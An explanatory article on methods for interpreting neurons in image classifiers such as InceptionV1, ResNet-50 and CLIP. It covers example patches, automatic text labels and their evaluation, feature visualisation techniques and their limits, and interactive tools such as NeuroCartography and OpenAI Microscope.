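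Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Their result may not apply to image classifiers, and the curve neurons in InceptionV1 passed much stricter tests than a look at their top images. But top images can mislead in vision too. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on each photograph. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the neuron most.

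| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 of 50,000 | 0.26% |
| 100 of 50,000 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 of 50,000 | 31% |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 77% |

Each of the top 15 photographs accounts for about nine times as much of a neuron's effect as an average photograph, but 15 photographs are too few to contribute much to the total. A description based on them therefore leaves almost all of the neuron's effect unexamined. The calculation counts helpful and harmful changes alike, so it does not prove that moderate activations have a clear meaning.

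Oikarinen and Weng also split each neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and plotted which classes appeared in each. The strongest activations of neuron 136 came from images of snow and skiing, while weaker ones came from images of dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng interpret these as two distinct roles. Alternatively, some of the dogs may have been standing in snow, as huskies often are in photographs. A heat overlay would help to check this. For neuron 140, the ranges contained different kinds of birds, so looking at weaker activations only refined the original interpretation.

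### Written labels

A label such as "dog face" lets people search a network without inspecting every neuron. Park and colleagues wrote NeuroCartography's labels by hand, which takes too long for large networks. Many automatic methods still rely on the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, uses the whole range of activation. It starts with a long list of concepts, including the names of ImageNet's classes and 6,800 English nouns. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, estimates the probability *P*(*c* | *x*) that concept *c* is present in photograph *x*. The method then looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the neuron's activation:

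$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

It adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would improve the prediction too little. This takes about four seconds per neuron, so labelling the 5,488 main neurons of InceptionV1 would take around six hours.

We can treat each of the invented neuron's activations as the middle of its range, and anything below 2 as zero. If SigLIP recognised dog faces and carpets perfectly, the best weights would be the neuron's average activations for each, giving the label "2.8 × carpet + 0.8 × dog face". This is a much better summary than "dog face", but it doesn't show that the strongest activations come from dogs, so it should appear next to the patches rather than replace them.

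### How accurate are the labels?

Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images is not enough to check the label, because it may also fit images that don't activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not on photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three active photographs, so it does as well as "pet", although it also fits the other three. Checking only whether every photograph that fits the label activates the neuron gives "dog" a perfect score, although it misses the cat. Jaccard similarity penalizes both errors, giving "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

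Of 18 scoring methods tested, only five could distinguish a correct label from one that was too narrow or too broad, among them Jaccard similarity and correlation. For the invented neuron, "dog face" fits 57 of the top 60 photographs and "carpet" fits none. Over the whole dataset, however, the correlation with the neuron's activation is 0.12 for "dog face" and 0.66 for "carpet".

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used correlation to compare five automatic methods on 200 neurons, half from ResNet-50 and half from a vision transformer. Paid online workers marked which photographs matched each label. Checking all 50,000 photographs for every label would have been too expensive, and a random sample of 90 would rarely contain a match. For a concept that appears in 50 of the 50,000, such a sample contains 0.09 matches on average.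 The researchers therefore favoured photographs where the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate suggested that a match would be informative, then corrected the calculation for this choice. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

Workers made mistakes about 13% of the time, so the researchers combined their answers with SigLIP's estimates. The researchers also calculated the scores without SigLIP in that step. The table shows averages across the two networks.

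| Method | Correlation, workers and SigLIP | Correlation, workers only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| INVERT | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Even the best score, a correlation of 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Mistakes by workers probably lowered the scores, and a single concept can't describe a mixed neuron well. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron with several concepts, reached 0.38 on ResNet-50 in the 2024 paper, but that test used a SigLIP model instead of people.

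MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models and can write detailed labels, but they did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the labels from these two methods fit the strongest activations too narrowly and vary more in quality. Linear Explanations' lead in the first column is less certain than it looks, because the method used SigLIP to write its labels and the scoring also relied on SigLIP. When the scoring relied on workers only, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was small compared with the margin of error.

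A label can also describe when a neuron is active without identifying what the network uses it for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model. On most tasks, changing the neurons whose labels matched a concept affected the model's behaviour about as much as changing random neurons, so the labels were little help in choosing which neurons to edit.

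Researchers still label units from their strongest patches. In NeuronEye, Yan and colleagues find the images that most activate each unit, locate the strongest patches and ask an external model to summarise what they share. They use the labels only to sort units into 64 groups, for which a rough description may be enough. The system then uses these groups to help a model answer questions about images, and it raised one model's overall score on a visual reasoning test from 78.5% to 81.6%. This suggests that the system as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a group can be useful even if many of its labels are wrong.

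## How are feature visualisations made, and can they be trusted?

To make a feature visualisation, a program changes the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron is strongly active. Example patches, by contrast, can only show things that someone photographed. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to 2009, when Erhan and others used it on an earlier kind of network. Simonyan and others applied it to image classifiers in 2013. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is the source of the standard method, and its images come from InceptionV1.

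### Following the gradient

To make a feature visualisation, a program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and measures the neuron's activation. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the activation would change if each pixel value increased slightly. It adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the images.

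Let *f*(**x**) be the neuron's activation on the image **x**, averaged over all positions of its activation map. The program looks for

$$\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} f(\mathbf{x})\qquad\text{by repeating}\qquad \mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}+\eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf{x}}$$

where *η* sets the size of each step. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this can only be expected to find a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting noise can therefore lead to a different picture.

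An image for InceptionV1 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers to adjust, and *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image. At that rate, making one image for each of the network's 5,488 main neurons takes about 14 million runs of the network. That is eleven times as many runs as it takes to find example patches for all of them, because a single run on a photograph gives every neuron's activations.

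Maximising a neuron's average activation over all positions favours images that activate it everywhere, so the picture for a neuron with a small receptive field repeats the same texture. A dozen dog snouts in a visualisation do not mean that the neuron detects groups of dogs. The alternative is to maximise the activation at a single position. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a catalogue of images for the main layers, often finds this more helpful from mixed4c onwards.

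### Why the plain method produces noise

In practice, this procedure mostly produces fine-grained static. The image strongly activates the neuron, but a person sees almost nothing in it. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that fool a classifier.

Suppose, for example, that images have only two ingredients, broad stripes of strength *s* and a one-pixel checkerboard of strength *c*, and that a neuron's activation is *s* + 3*c*. In photographs, *s* goes up to 10 but *c* never exceeds 0.1, so the checkerboard adds at most 0.3 to the activation, and anyone looking at photographs would call this a stripe neuron. But feature visualisation follows the gradient, which is (1, 3), so each step adds three times as much checkerboard as stripe. When the stripes reach 5, the checkerboard is at 15 and contributes 45 of the neuron's activation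 of 50.

Training does little to remove a sensitivity that photographs never trigger. The network's design probably contributes to the noise too. According to *Feature Visualization*, layers that move their filters several pixels at a time, or that pool neighbouring values, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The article adds that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

### Shifts, waves and penalties

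A small random shift before each step removes much of the noise. If a checkerboard moves by one pixel, its black squares land where the white ones were, so *c* turns into −*c*. Over many shifts, its effect on the gradient cancels out, while broad stripes barely change. The program is now looking for an image that excites the neuron on average over a set of random transformations *τ*:

$$\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(\mathbf{x}))\big]$$

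At each step, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Another remedy changes how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into waves and back. The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that typical amounts of each wave have the same size. In the example, this rescaling is *s* = 10*u* and *c* = 0.1*v*. The gradient for (*u*, *v*) is (10, 0.3), so a step of size *η* adds 100*η* of stripe and 0.03*η* of checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* does something similar for colours, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

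This rescaling does not change which images are best, because the neuron is still the same function. It changes the direction of steepest ascent, and so which of many local maxima the program reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to cleaner images.

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty *R*(**x**) for unnatural images, with a weight *λ*:

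$$\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; f(\mathbf{x})-\lambda R(\mathbf{x})$$

Simonyan's group penalised large pixel values. Grün and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi with adding total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the images look much more natural. For a row of six pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the squared differences add up to 5. For a smooth ramp from 0 to 1, they add up to 0.2. For a sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), they add up to 1, five times as much as for the ramp, so the penalty also blurs outlines that the neuron may respond to. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback.

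### Several images for one neuron

The program normally returns one extreme image, which may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* gets around this by making several images at once and rewarding them for being different. For each image, it computes a table *G* with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

which is large if channels *i* and *j* are active at the same positions. This is co-activation again, measured within one synthetic image. The diversity term compares the tables of all pairs of images *p* and *q*, each written out as a long list of numbers:

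$$C=-\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{G_p\cdot G_q}{\lVert G_p\rVert\,\lVert G_q\rVert}$$

The program then maximises the activations and *C* together. *G* sums over positions, so replacing a dog's face with fur counts as a difference, but moving the face to another corner does not.

For neuron 143 of mixed4a, a single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Diverse images for neuron 9 of mixed5a showed several types of ball. Those for neuron 55 of mixed4e, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, showed cats, foxes and cars.

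The weight *w* of the diversity term affects how much the method finds. Suppose that, for the invented neuron that responds to dog faces and carpets, the best image of a dog face reaches an activation of 10 and the best carpet reaches 7. Two nearly identical dog faces score 20 − 2*w*. A dog face and a carpet whose tables have a similarity of 0.2 score 17 − 0.4*w*. The second score is higher only if *w* is above about 1.9, so with a smaller weight the carpet never appears. But a large weight can introduce unrelated things, such as stray eyes, or separate images in unnatural ways. *Feature Visualization* reports that its images didn't clearly separate footballs from golf and tennis balls, which would have been preferable.

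### What drives a neuron and what accompanies it

People often photograph dogs on lawns, so the example patches for a dog neuron may be full of grass. If grass doesn't raise the neuron's activation, the gradient won't lead the program to draw any in a synthetic image. The main argument for synthetic images in *Feature Visualization* is that they can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely tends to appear nearby.

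A program can also make a synthetic image for two neurons at once by maximising the sum of their activations. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined a "black and white" neuron with a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black and white mosaic. The activation atlas extends this method to whole activation vectors, using a modified objective.

The trouble is that the separation only works if the program is free to draw what it likes, and a free program draws static. Every remedy is an assumption about what images should look like, and it shapes the result. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this precisely. Maximising *f*(**x**) − *λR*(**x**) gives the same image as finding the most probable one when probability is proportional to

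$$e^{f(\mathbf{x})}\,e^{-\lambda R(\mathbf{x})}$$

The second factor acts as a guess about which images are likely, made before looking at the neuron. If a neuron detects fine mesh or woven cloth, the shifts and penalties that remove static would also weaken that pattern, and the visualisation might look like a smooth grey surface.

*Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum of constraints, from weak to strong. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike anything the network normally receives, while strong constraints produce realistic images but can reintroduce those correlations. Methods at the strong end let an image generator draw the picture, so it may be unclear what came from the neuron and what came from the generator.

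Feature visualisations of neurons in late layers are often hard to interpret. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* finds mixed5a harder to interpret than earlier layers and describes the images for mixed5b as "mostly nonsensical collages". These two layers contain 1,856 of the 5,488 main neurons, about a third.

An interpretable image doesn't prove that a neuron is meaningful. *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations of neurons also often produce interpretable images, though less often than single neurons do. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar for the sentences that most strongly activate random directions in BERT.

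### Deeper and newer networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 recipe fails on newer networks, however many random transformations one adds. They used a vision transformer to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that these images had far more fine detail than photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

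Their method, MACO, fixes the amount of detail in advance. Each wave has a magnitude *r*, which is its strength, and a phase *φ*, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here ℱ⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. In the example with stripes and a checkerboard, the amounts *s* and *c* would stay at the levels found in photographs, and the program could only change where the stripes go. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

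The MACO paper compares 500 MACO images with images from the 2017 method on three networks. One score is the distance between an image and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's own intermediate layers. Another is the average share of images that six other classifiers assign to the intended class.

| Network | Distance from real images: MACO | Distance: 2017 method | Recognised by other classifiers: MACO | Recognised: 2017 method |
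|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 81% | 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 64% | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 91% | 38% |

The second comparison is more convincing because the other classifiers were not used to make the images. A third score, which compares the whole collection of synthetic images with real ones, improved by only 2% to 8%. All three scores apply only to images made for classes. The neurons on a co-activation map are in the middle of the network, where there is no correct answer to compare an image with.

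Images that look more natural also activate the network less. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's cropping, noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. They acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that some features may only be visible in an image with an unnatural mixture of waves.

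Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO still produces repetitive patterns on large networks. Instead of maximising the activation, their program tries to give the synthetic image the same spread of activations in each channel as a set of real reference images. Suppose a channel responds to dog snouts, and its activations at four positions are 9, 8, 6 and 7 in the synthetic image, and 0, 9, 1 and 0 in the reference. The program sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the synthetic image are 9, 1, 0 and 0. It then reduces the squared differences between the activations and their targets, which penalises the three extra snouts but not the strongest one.

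For a neuron in a middle layer, VITAL's reference images are the patches that activate the neuron most, so the method has the same weaknesses as top examples. Its picture of the neuron for dog faces and carpets would be based on dog faces alone. It could also copy the lawn behind the dogs. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron being visualised, though how well this works depends on the estimate. The method takes two to three minutes per neuron in a middle layer, so InceptionV1 would take eight to eleven days.

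Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, their program nudges the picture in the direction that raises the activation *s*(**x**) of a chosen unit. If *p*(**x**) is the probability of an image under the generator, the aim is to draw samples from

$$q(\mathbf{x})\propto p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{\beta s(\mathbf{x})}$$

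where *β* sets the strength of the nudge. This gives a range of typical images instead of one extreme. They tested it on 100 features learned from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four human raters gave the results an average of 2.9 out of 4 for how clearly the pictures shared a meaning, against 1.9 for MACO. The raters judged clarity, though, and nobody checked whether their descriptions predicted what else activates the feature.

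The formula also explains why the lawn returns. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on the 1% of photographs that show dogs and 0 on the rest. Suppose also that 80% of the dogs are on lawns, and that the feature does not respond to grass. With *β* = 1, each dog photograph becomes *e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 times as likely relative to the others, so 60% of the samples show dogs. Of these, 80% still have lawns, because the formula keeps the natural proportions among images with equal activation. Zhou and colleagues mention a different risk, that favouring natural images can hide unnatural patterns that affect the model. Their method is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

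None of these methods has displaced the others. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons that contribute most to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features learned by a sparse autoencoder. It applies random transformations and penalises total variation and large pixel values, which is close to what people did in 2017.

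### Does the network treat them like photographs?

If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on an ordinary InceptionV1. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 method, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs. They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares how activations rank rather than their exact sizes.

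They put the results on a scale set by photographs. If *v* is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, *s* the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and *d* the correlation between photographs of different classes, the score is

$$\frac{v-d}{s-d}$$

A score of 1 means that a visualisation of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

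This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such an image to explain how a network gets from pixels to "cat". However, the low scores in early layers are weaker evidence than they seem. Those layers respond to edges and textures, so two cat photographs may be barely more alike there than a cat and a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers only where *s* and *d* differed by less than 0.01, so a layer with *s* = 0.32 and *d* = 0.30 would still count, and a tiny difference in *v* would change its score a lot. They accept that early layers may differ and base their argument on the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

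The test also puts synthetic images at a disadvantage in two ways. The correlation covers every channel at every position, so an image with cat faces all over it may score badly even if it excites the right channels. Averaging each channel over its positions first would be fairer. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which raise *s*, while a good visualisation should leave them out. It isn't clear how much of the gap this explains. The test also doesn't cover visualisations of neurons in middle layers, such as the curve neurons of mixed3b, for which other evidence is much better.

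Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network whose visualisations are completely misleading although it treats photographs almost exactly as before.

The closest thing to a reply is Prototype Generation, a method by Tagade and Rumbelow. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) says the method is meant to produce images that follow more natural paths through the network, the property Geirhos and colleagues measured. For the competition, where entrants looked for hidden triggers planted in a network, Tagade and Rumbelow stopped maximising the class score because maximising it tended to hide subtler features behind stronger ones. They expected the method to be hard to use this way at scale. VITAL would probably do better on Geirhos and colleagues' test as well, since it copies the activations of real images in several layers. But a method that optimises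 for something close to the test could pass it without explaining the neuron any better.

### How much does a maximum reveal?

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general result. In their setup, a neuron's activation is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a perfect visualisation method provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The task is to predict the activation for any new image. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. No rule based on the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron and any rule, there is another function with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image.

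Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it only ever rises as its inputs rise, doesn't reduce the guaranteed error. For convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere, the guaranteed error could at best fall to a quarter of the range. Exact prediction is only certain for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, and an image has 150,528 inputs. Except in a few very restricted cases, the visualisation also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

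The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues don't know how often ordinary training produces neurons like their counterexamples, and they note that people in experiments predict activations better than chance using visualisations. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, although *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that such photographs helped viewers more than synthetic images did in every model it tested.

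Feature visualisations may be more trustworthy for some neurons than for others. Geirhos and colleagues studied 84 neurons of InceptionV1, starting from photographs that already excited each neuron and measuring how sharply the gradient changed direction over the first few optimisation steps. Neurons with straighter paths were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). The relationship weakened over longer paths and did not appear with a second measure of straightness, so they call the evidence preliminary.

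They recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm what a neuron does, and always alongside real examples. For example, a visualisation of the neuron that responds to both dog faces and carpets would probably show a dog's face, as would a visualisation of a neuron that responds only to dog faces. Running the network on a few photographs of carpets would distinguish the two neurons.

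## How do interactive tools join maps, patches and visualisations?

Patches, synthetic images and maps each leave out something that the others show, so researchers rarely rely on only one. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which sorts early neurons into families, combines feature visualisations with dataset examples. It also covers how the previous layer builds a feature and how the next layer uses it. Doing this by hand means switching between scripts, folders of images and lists of neuron numbers. Interactive tools put the pictures on one screen and link them, so selecting a neuron in one view highlights it in the others.

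### A Maltese in NeuroCartography

Park and colleagues introduce their tool with the example of a user, Sarah, who wants to know how InceptionV1 recognises a Maltese, a small white dog with long fur. She picks the class from a menu, and the Graph View draws the part of the network that matters most for that class, layer by layer. Each circle is a single neuron or a cluster of neurons, and thicker lines mean stronger connections.

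Sarah selects a cluster labelled "dog face". A popup shows example patches for its members, and the same neurons turn pink on the map of all neurons. One of them, neuron 734, is far from the rest. The graph could not show this because it draws the whole cluster as one circle. When she selects neuron 734 on the map, another panel lists its neighbours with their patches. The neighbours include a "furry body" neuron from mixed4e and a "furry head" neuron from mixed4d, so this part of the map also seems to hold neurons for dogs.

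The graph and the map group neuron 734 differently because they use different evidence. The graph's clusters depend on whether neurons in one layer are active at the same positions, while the map depends on which top images neurons share, across all layers. Neuron 734 may respond to the faces of long-haired dogs, whose photographs also excite neurons for fur. Or it may be a fur neuron that the clustering put with the dog faces by mistake, which can happen because a match on a single image is enough. Its activation maps on a few photographs of a Maltese would help decide, since a fur neuron should also be active over the dog's back.

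### Which clusters does the graph show?

For each photograph of a class, the program finds the five most active neurons in each layer. A neuron's importance to the class is the number of photographs for which it is in the top five. A cluster's importance is the average importance of its neurons, or of its ten most important neurons if it has more than ten. A slider hides clusters whose importance is below a chosen value.

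The average can hide an important neuron. Suppose one neuron in a cluster of ten is in the top five for 900 photographs and the other nine are in the top five for 100 each. The cluster's importance is 180, so a cutoff of 200 would hide the whole cluster, including the neuron that scores 900.

A neuron is important here if it is very active on Maltese photographs, which is different from causing the network to classify an image as "Maltese". Some neurons activate more strongly than others on almost any image, so they could be in the top five for hundreds of classes. Dividing each neuron's count for this class by its average count over all classes would show which neurons are especially active on Maltese photographs.

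The program scores connections in a similar way. For each photograph, it multiplies the earlier neuron's activation map by the weights that lead to the later neuron, and takes the highest result. It then counts the photographs for which the connection carries one of the strong signals, and averages these counts between clusters. Because the score uses real photographs and the network's own weights, it is better evidence of a connection than closeness on the map. But a strong signal from one neuron may have no effect if negative signals from others cancel it.

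### The concept cascade

NeuroCartography also lets users activate a cluster of neurons without showing the network an image. The program sets every value in those neurons' activation maps to 1 and passes the signal through the later layers. Park and colleagues call the result a concept cascade. When they activated the "dog face" cluster in mixed4c, the cascade reached "furry dog face" neurons in later layers. It also reached clusters that matter less for the Maltese class, such as "bear face" and "black dog face".

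If all the other neurons in the layer are at zero, the first step of a cascade amounts to adding up weights. Let *G* be the set of neurons in the cluster. Away from the edges of the grid, neuron *k* in the next layer has the activation

$$a_k=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{i,j}\sum_{c\in G}w_k(i,j,c)\Big)$$

which is the constant *b* plus all the weights from the cluster to neuron *k*. On a photograph, many other neurons are active too, and their contributions can change the result completely. Here are two invented neurons, with a photograph of a Maltese on which the neurons for faces, fur and floppy ears all have an activation of 4.

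| Neuron | Activation (zero if negative) | On the photograph | In the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dog face | 2 × face + 2 × fur − 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Bear face | face − 2 × floppy ear | 0 | 1 |

The cascade misses the first neuron, which activates only when both a face and fur are present. It finds the second, which the photograph doesn't activate at all, since a bear has no floppy ears.

A cascade also discards positions. The car neuron in mixed4c responds to windows above and wheels below. If its weights for wheels are positive at the bottom of its kernel and negative at the top, then activating a wheel cluster everywhere makes the positive and negative contributions cancel out, and the cascade doesn't reach the car neuron. Setting the activation to 1 also affects the result, because activations have no fixed scale. A value of 1 could be a strong response for one neuron and a very weak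 one for another, and a different value could push other neurons above zero.

A cascade suggests which later neurons may depend on a cluster. One could test this by running the network on photographs of dogs, setting the "dog face" cluster to zero and measuring how much the activations of the "furry dog face" neurons drop. As a control, one could instead set equally active neurons from other clusters to zero and compare the drops.

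A cascade takes no image as input, so the signal from "dog face" is the same whichever breed the user has selected, and only the importance scores differ. Park and colleagues see this cascade as a backbone that several breeds share, because its path includes clusters that matter for the Maltese, the Beagle and the Appenzeller. The overlap shows that these breeds excite many of the same neurons, which is plausible, but the three breeds aren't independent evidence for the path.

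### Watermarks and curves

Park and colleagues noticed a few neurons on the map that were very far from all the others. Their patches showed watermarks. When they selected one of these neurons, 337 of mixed5b, its closest neighbours were also watermark neurons, including neuron 342 of mixed4c and neuron 296 of mixed4e. The clustering had already grouped the ones in mixed5b, but it only works within a layer, so it couldn't have linked them to the ones in mixed4c and mixed4e.

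We would expect this isolation in a map based on co-activation. People put watermarks on photographs of cars, dogs and pineapples. If watermarks are equally common on everything, a watermark neuron and a dog neuron share no more top images than expected by chance. Dog neurons and car neurons may share just as few, but they are linked through other neurons. Dog neurons share images with neurons for grass and people, which share images with street neurons, and street neurons share images with car neurons. Chains like this connect most of the map, and watermark neurons have few links to them.

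The first stage of clustering puts the curve neurons together and the second separates them by orientation, so the graph has no single circle for curves. Park and colleagues instead activated one curve neuron in mixed3b and used the cascade to find more curve neurons in other layers. This fits with *Curve Detectors*, which reports that every vision model its researchers explored in detail contains such neurons. The cascade finds candidates quickly, but showing that a candidate detects curves still requires tests like those Olah and colleagues ran.

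Both discoveries depended on linked views. The watermark neurons looked unusual on the map, and the patches showed what was unusual about them. The tool doesn't help in this way with polysemantic neurons, because it can't put one neuron in several places on the map. It also shows neurons from all layers together, so a neuron for a simple texture can appear beside one for a whole animal. Park and colleagues plan to let users choose which layers to show.

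### A page for every neuron

OpenAI's *Microscope*, launched in 2020, gives each neuron of several well-known image classifiers a page with its own web address. InfoQ's *Open AI Microscope* (2020) explains that users choose a location in a network and a technique for viewing it. The techniques include feature visualisations, the dataset images that activate the neuron most strongly, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images.

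In OpenAI's example, a researcher might propose that neuron 447 of mixed4c is a car detector built from a wheel detector (neuron 373) and a window detector (neuron 237) in mixed4b. Anyone can open the three neurons' pages and see whether the labels fit. The pages also remove doubt about which neurons the researcher means, which is otherwise a problem because several versions of InceptionV1 are in use.

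However, pictures can show only that the three neurons respond to cars, wheels and windows. Whether the car neuron is built from the other two depends on the weights between them, and none of the techniques that InfoQ lists shows weights. Wheels and windows appear in most photographs of cars, so the three neurons would have similar top images even if the car neuron took its input from elsewhere.

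Sources differ on how many models Microscope covered at launch. InfoQ counts eight, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* counts nine, and OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers. The models included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet. VentureBeat reports that the collection had millions of images and that OpenAI saw its main value in giving researchers "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over many years.

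Anyone could already make these images without Microscope because the code was public, but OpenAI estimates that visualising networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope provides the images ready-made, so looking up a neuron takes seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI credits this speed with helping its researchers find unexpected neurons, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one.

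A lookup tool requires users to know which neuron to look up. Someone who opens the page for neuron 447, which responds to cars, won't learn that other neurons in the same layer do too. A co-activation map could serve as an index to such pages.

### Neurons that read

In 2021, OpenAI applied patches and feature visualisations to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. OpenAI found that most neurons it examined in the RN50x4 version were easy to interpret. Many responded to a theme rather than a particular shape or texture. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. Others seem to respond to art styles or to the number of things in a picture. OpenAI calls these multimodal neurons, after neurons in the human brain that respond to both a famous person's photograph and their written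 name.

Such a neuron is hard to classify with the vocabulary developed for InceptionV1. Its images have little in common visually, like those of the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars, but a person can easily say what connects them. OpenAI treats these neurons as extreme cases of neurons that respond to different versions of one thing.

The choice of photographs matters even more for CLIP than for InceptionV1. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which someone outside OpenAI published, provides up to 100 top ImageNet images for each of 2,560 neurons in RN50x4. ImageNet has several classes of spider but none for comic-book heroes, so the top images for the Spider-Man neuron could suggest an ordinary spider detector. A co-activation map based on the same photographs would probably place the neuron among those for insects and webs.

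OpenAI used what it had learned about one neuron to fool CLIP. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the text "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. Handwritten notes in front of the camera can work too. This is good evidence that written text can override what else is in the picture, but weaker evidence of neuron 1330's role, because the dollar signs must also have changed the activations of many other neurons. Setting neuron 1330 to zero while leaving the dollar signs in place would show how much the mistake depends on it.

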